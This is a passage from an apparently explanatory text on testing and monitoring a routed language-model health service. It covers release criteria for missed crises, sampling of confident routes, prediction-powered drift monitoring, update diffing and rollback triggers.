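An operator can't calculate the whole service's safety by multiplying the error rates of its parts. Suppose the router misses 10% of crises and a later check on the answer misses 10% of the crises that reach it. If the errors were unrelated, only 1% of crises would get past both. But calm, technical wording may cause both to miss the same crisis. If the check misses half of the crises the router missed, 5% get through.

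The operator should run complete conversations through the router, specialists, default and reviewers, and grade what the user finally receives. The reviewers should work at normal staffing levels with a realistic evening queue, and their delays should count towards the grade.

Some tests should deliberately crash the router, make the default refuse, or take the reviewers offline. In each case, a user in crisis should still get emergency contacts immediately.

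### A pass-or-fail decision

Suppose the health service already uses a general model with all four sets of norms, and this model also did best on the training data. The operator tests it against the routed system on 400 crisis messages and 2,000 ordinary ones, all from unseen categories. Before looking at the results, it sets two conditions for release:

- The routed system must cause less total damage than the general model, by at least two standard errors.
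- The operator must be 95% confident that the routed system misses fewer than 10% of crises. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, this allows at most 29 misses in 400.

The last row uses the earlier costs and scales the results to 9,700 ordinary requests and 50 crises.

| Result | Routed system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Crises missed | 34 of 400 | 16 of 400 |
| Crises given the default's answer | 86 of 400 | 0 |
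| Ordinary users given a crisis reply | 60 of 2,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary users given a cautious answer | 200 of 2,000 | 660 of 2,000 |
| Total damage | 2,624 | 3,401 |

The routed system easily meets the condition on total damage. It leads the general model by 777 units, with a standard error of about 206 if the two systems' errors are unrelated. But it fails the condition on missed crises. Its measured miss rate of 8.5% is below 10%, but a router with a true rate of 10% would do at least this well about 18% of the time. The operator should keep the general model for now.

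The same router might miss only 12 of 400 crises in familiar categories and pass the test. An operator that tested it only on a random split of the data would release it.

The limit on missed crises also protects against a mistake in the cost matrix. If a missed crisis cost more than about 446 units instead of 100, the general model would have the lower total. The psychiatrist in the earlier example set that cost at 1,000.

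The operator can now try to improve the router, but it needs new test messages for the next attempt. If the operator kept adjusting the router until it passed on the same 400 messages, those messages would no longer show how the router handles unfamiliar crises.

### Sample the confident routes

After release, reviewers see the requests that the router defers. The operator also needs to check requests that the router sends on confidently, because otherwise no one would review them. Suppose the router defers 300 of 10,000 daily requests, and its first choice would have been wrong for 60 of those 300. Reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen requests from the other 9,700 and find that four went to the wrong specialist. That suggests about 194 confident errors a day, more than three times as many as among the deferred requests.

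Four errors give only a rough estimate, and the true number could be from about 50 to 490 a day. A month of samples would narrow the range. But 200 random requests contain only about one crisis, so the operator should also take extra samples where other evidence conflicts with the route, such as clinician answers sent to accounts without a verified licence. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator should weight each sampled request by the number it represents, so if reviewers read one in ten requests of some kind, each counts as ten.

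Complaints alone are a poor way to find routing faults. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, including a routing error related to context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August 2025, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic explained that the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports didn't reveal a single cause. A sudden fault can also start and end between weekly reviews, so the operator should monitor each route's share of traffic hourly.

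### Detect a gradual decline

Automatic graders can check far more answers than people can, but their errors bias the result. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small set of human labels to correct this bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = automatic rate on all other answers + (human rate − automatic rate) on the answers people checked

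Suppose an automatic grader marks 2% of the unchecked answers as wrong. On the answers that people also checked, the grader marks 1.8% as wrong and people mark 3%. Adding that gap of 1.2 percentage points to the 2% gives a corrected estimate of 3.2%.

The method puts a lower bound on the average error rate since release, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the old rate plus a tolerance. The operator can cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however bad the automatic grader is. But the alarm is not guaranteed to come quickly.

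In one test, the researchers started giving a language model harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Using one human label and 15 automatic labels per step, they got an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only human labels. Even with the automatic labels, they needed about 220 human labels to detect the problem after the error rate passed the limit.

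Averaging over the whole period since release also hides recent changes. If a router has a 1% error rate for 300 days and then 3% for 30 days, the average is still below 1.2%. The operator should also track the error rate over a recent period, such as the last two weeks, and should investigate a confirmed missed crisis without waiting for a statistical alarm.

### Test every update

An update to any part of the service can change where requests go. Abbas and colleagues propose keeping a fixed set of test requests and measuring the share whose outcome differs between versions:

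D = share of requests x for which gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)

Here gₜ(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it or passing it to a person. For the health service, the outcome should also include which specialist receives the request. If 12 of 1,000 test requests change destination, D is 1.2%, and reviewers can read all 12. A high D isn't necessarily bad, because the changes may be improvements. A specialist can also give a worse answer on the same route, so a D of zero doesn't prove the new version is safe. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring the answers and adding new requests that differ from the fixed set.

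*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes setting a separate limit for each category of risk, so that an improvement on common questions can't hide worse handling of crises. It also proposes running every test several times. A model that exceeds a limit triggers a response, such as changing the prompt or activating a fallback, and is then tested again.

### Recalibrate or roll back

Recalibration is enough when the router still ranks requests correctly but its probabilities are wrong. For example, crises might become more common in winter while still scoring higher than ordinary messages. If crises no longer score higher, the operator should go back to an earlier version or use a safer route. Before release, the operator should decide what will trigger each response, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.

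| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Answers go out with no matching routing decision | Send affected requests to the conservative default |
| A route's share of traffic jumps soon after an update | Roll back the update |
| Probabilities are wrong, but the ranking still holds | Recalibrate, then test again on new requests |
| Crises no longer score higher than ordinary messages | Roll back, or use the default if the old router has the same fault |
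| Missed crises clearly exceed the release limit | Send more uncertain requests to the default and roll back |
| A supplier changes the model behind a specialist | Repeat the paired and forced-misrouting tests before using it |

A rollback should restore the router, specialists, thresholds and common floor together. If the operator restores only last month's router, that router will send requests to this month's specialists, a combination nobody has tested.
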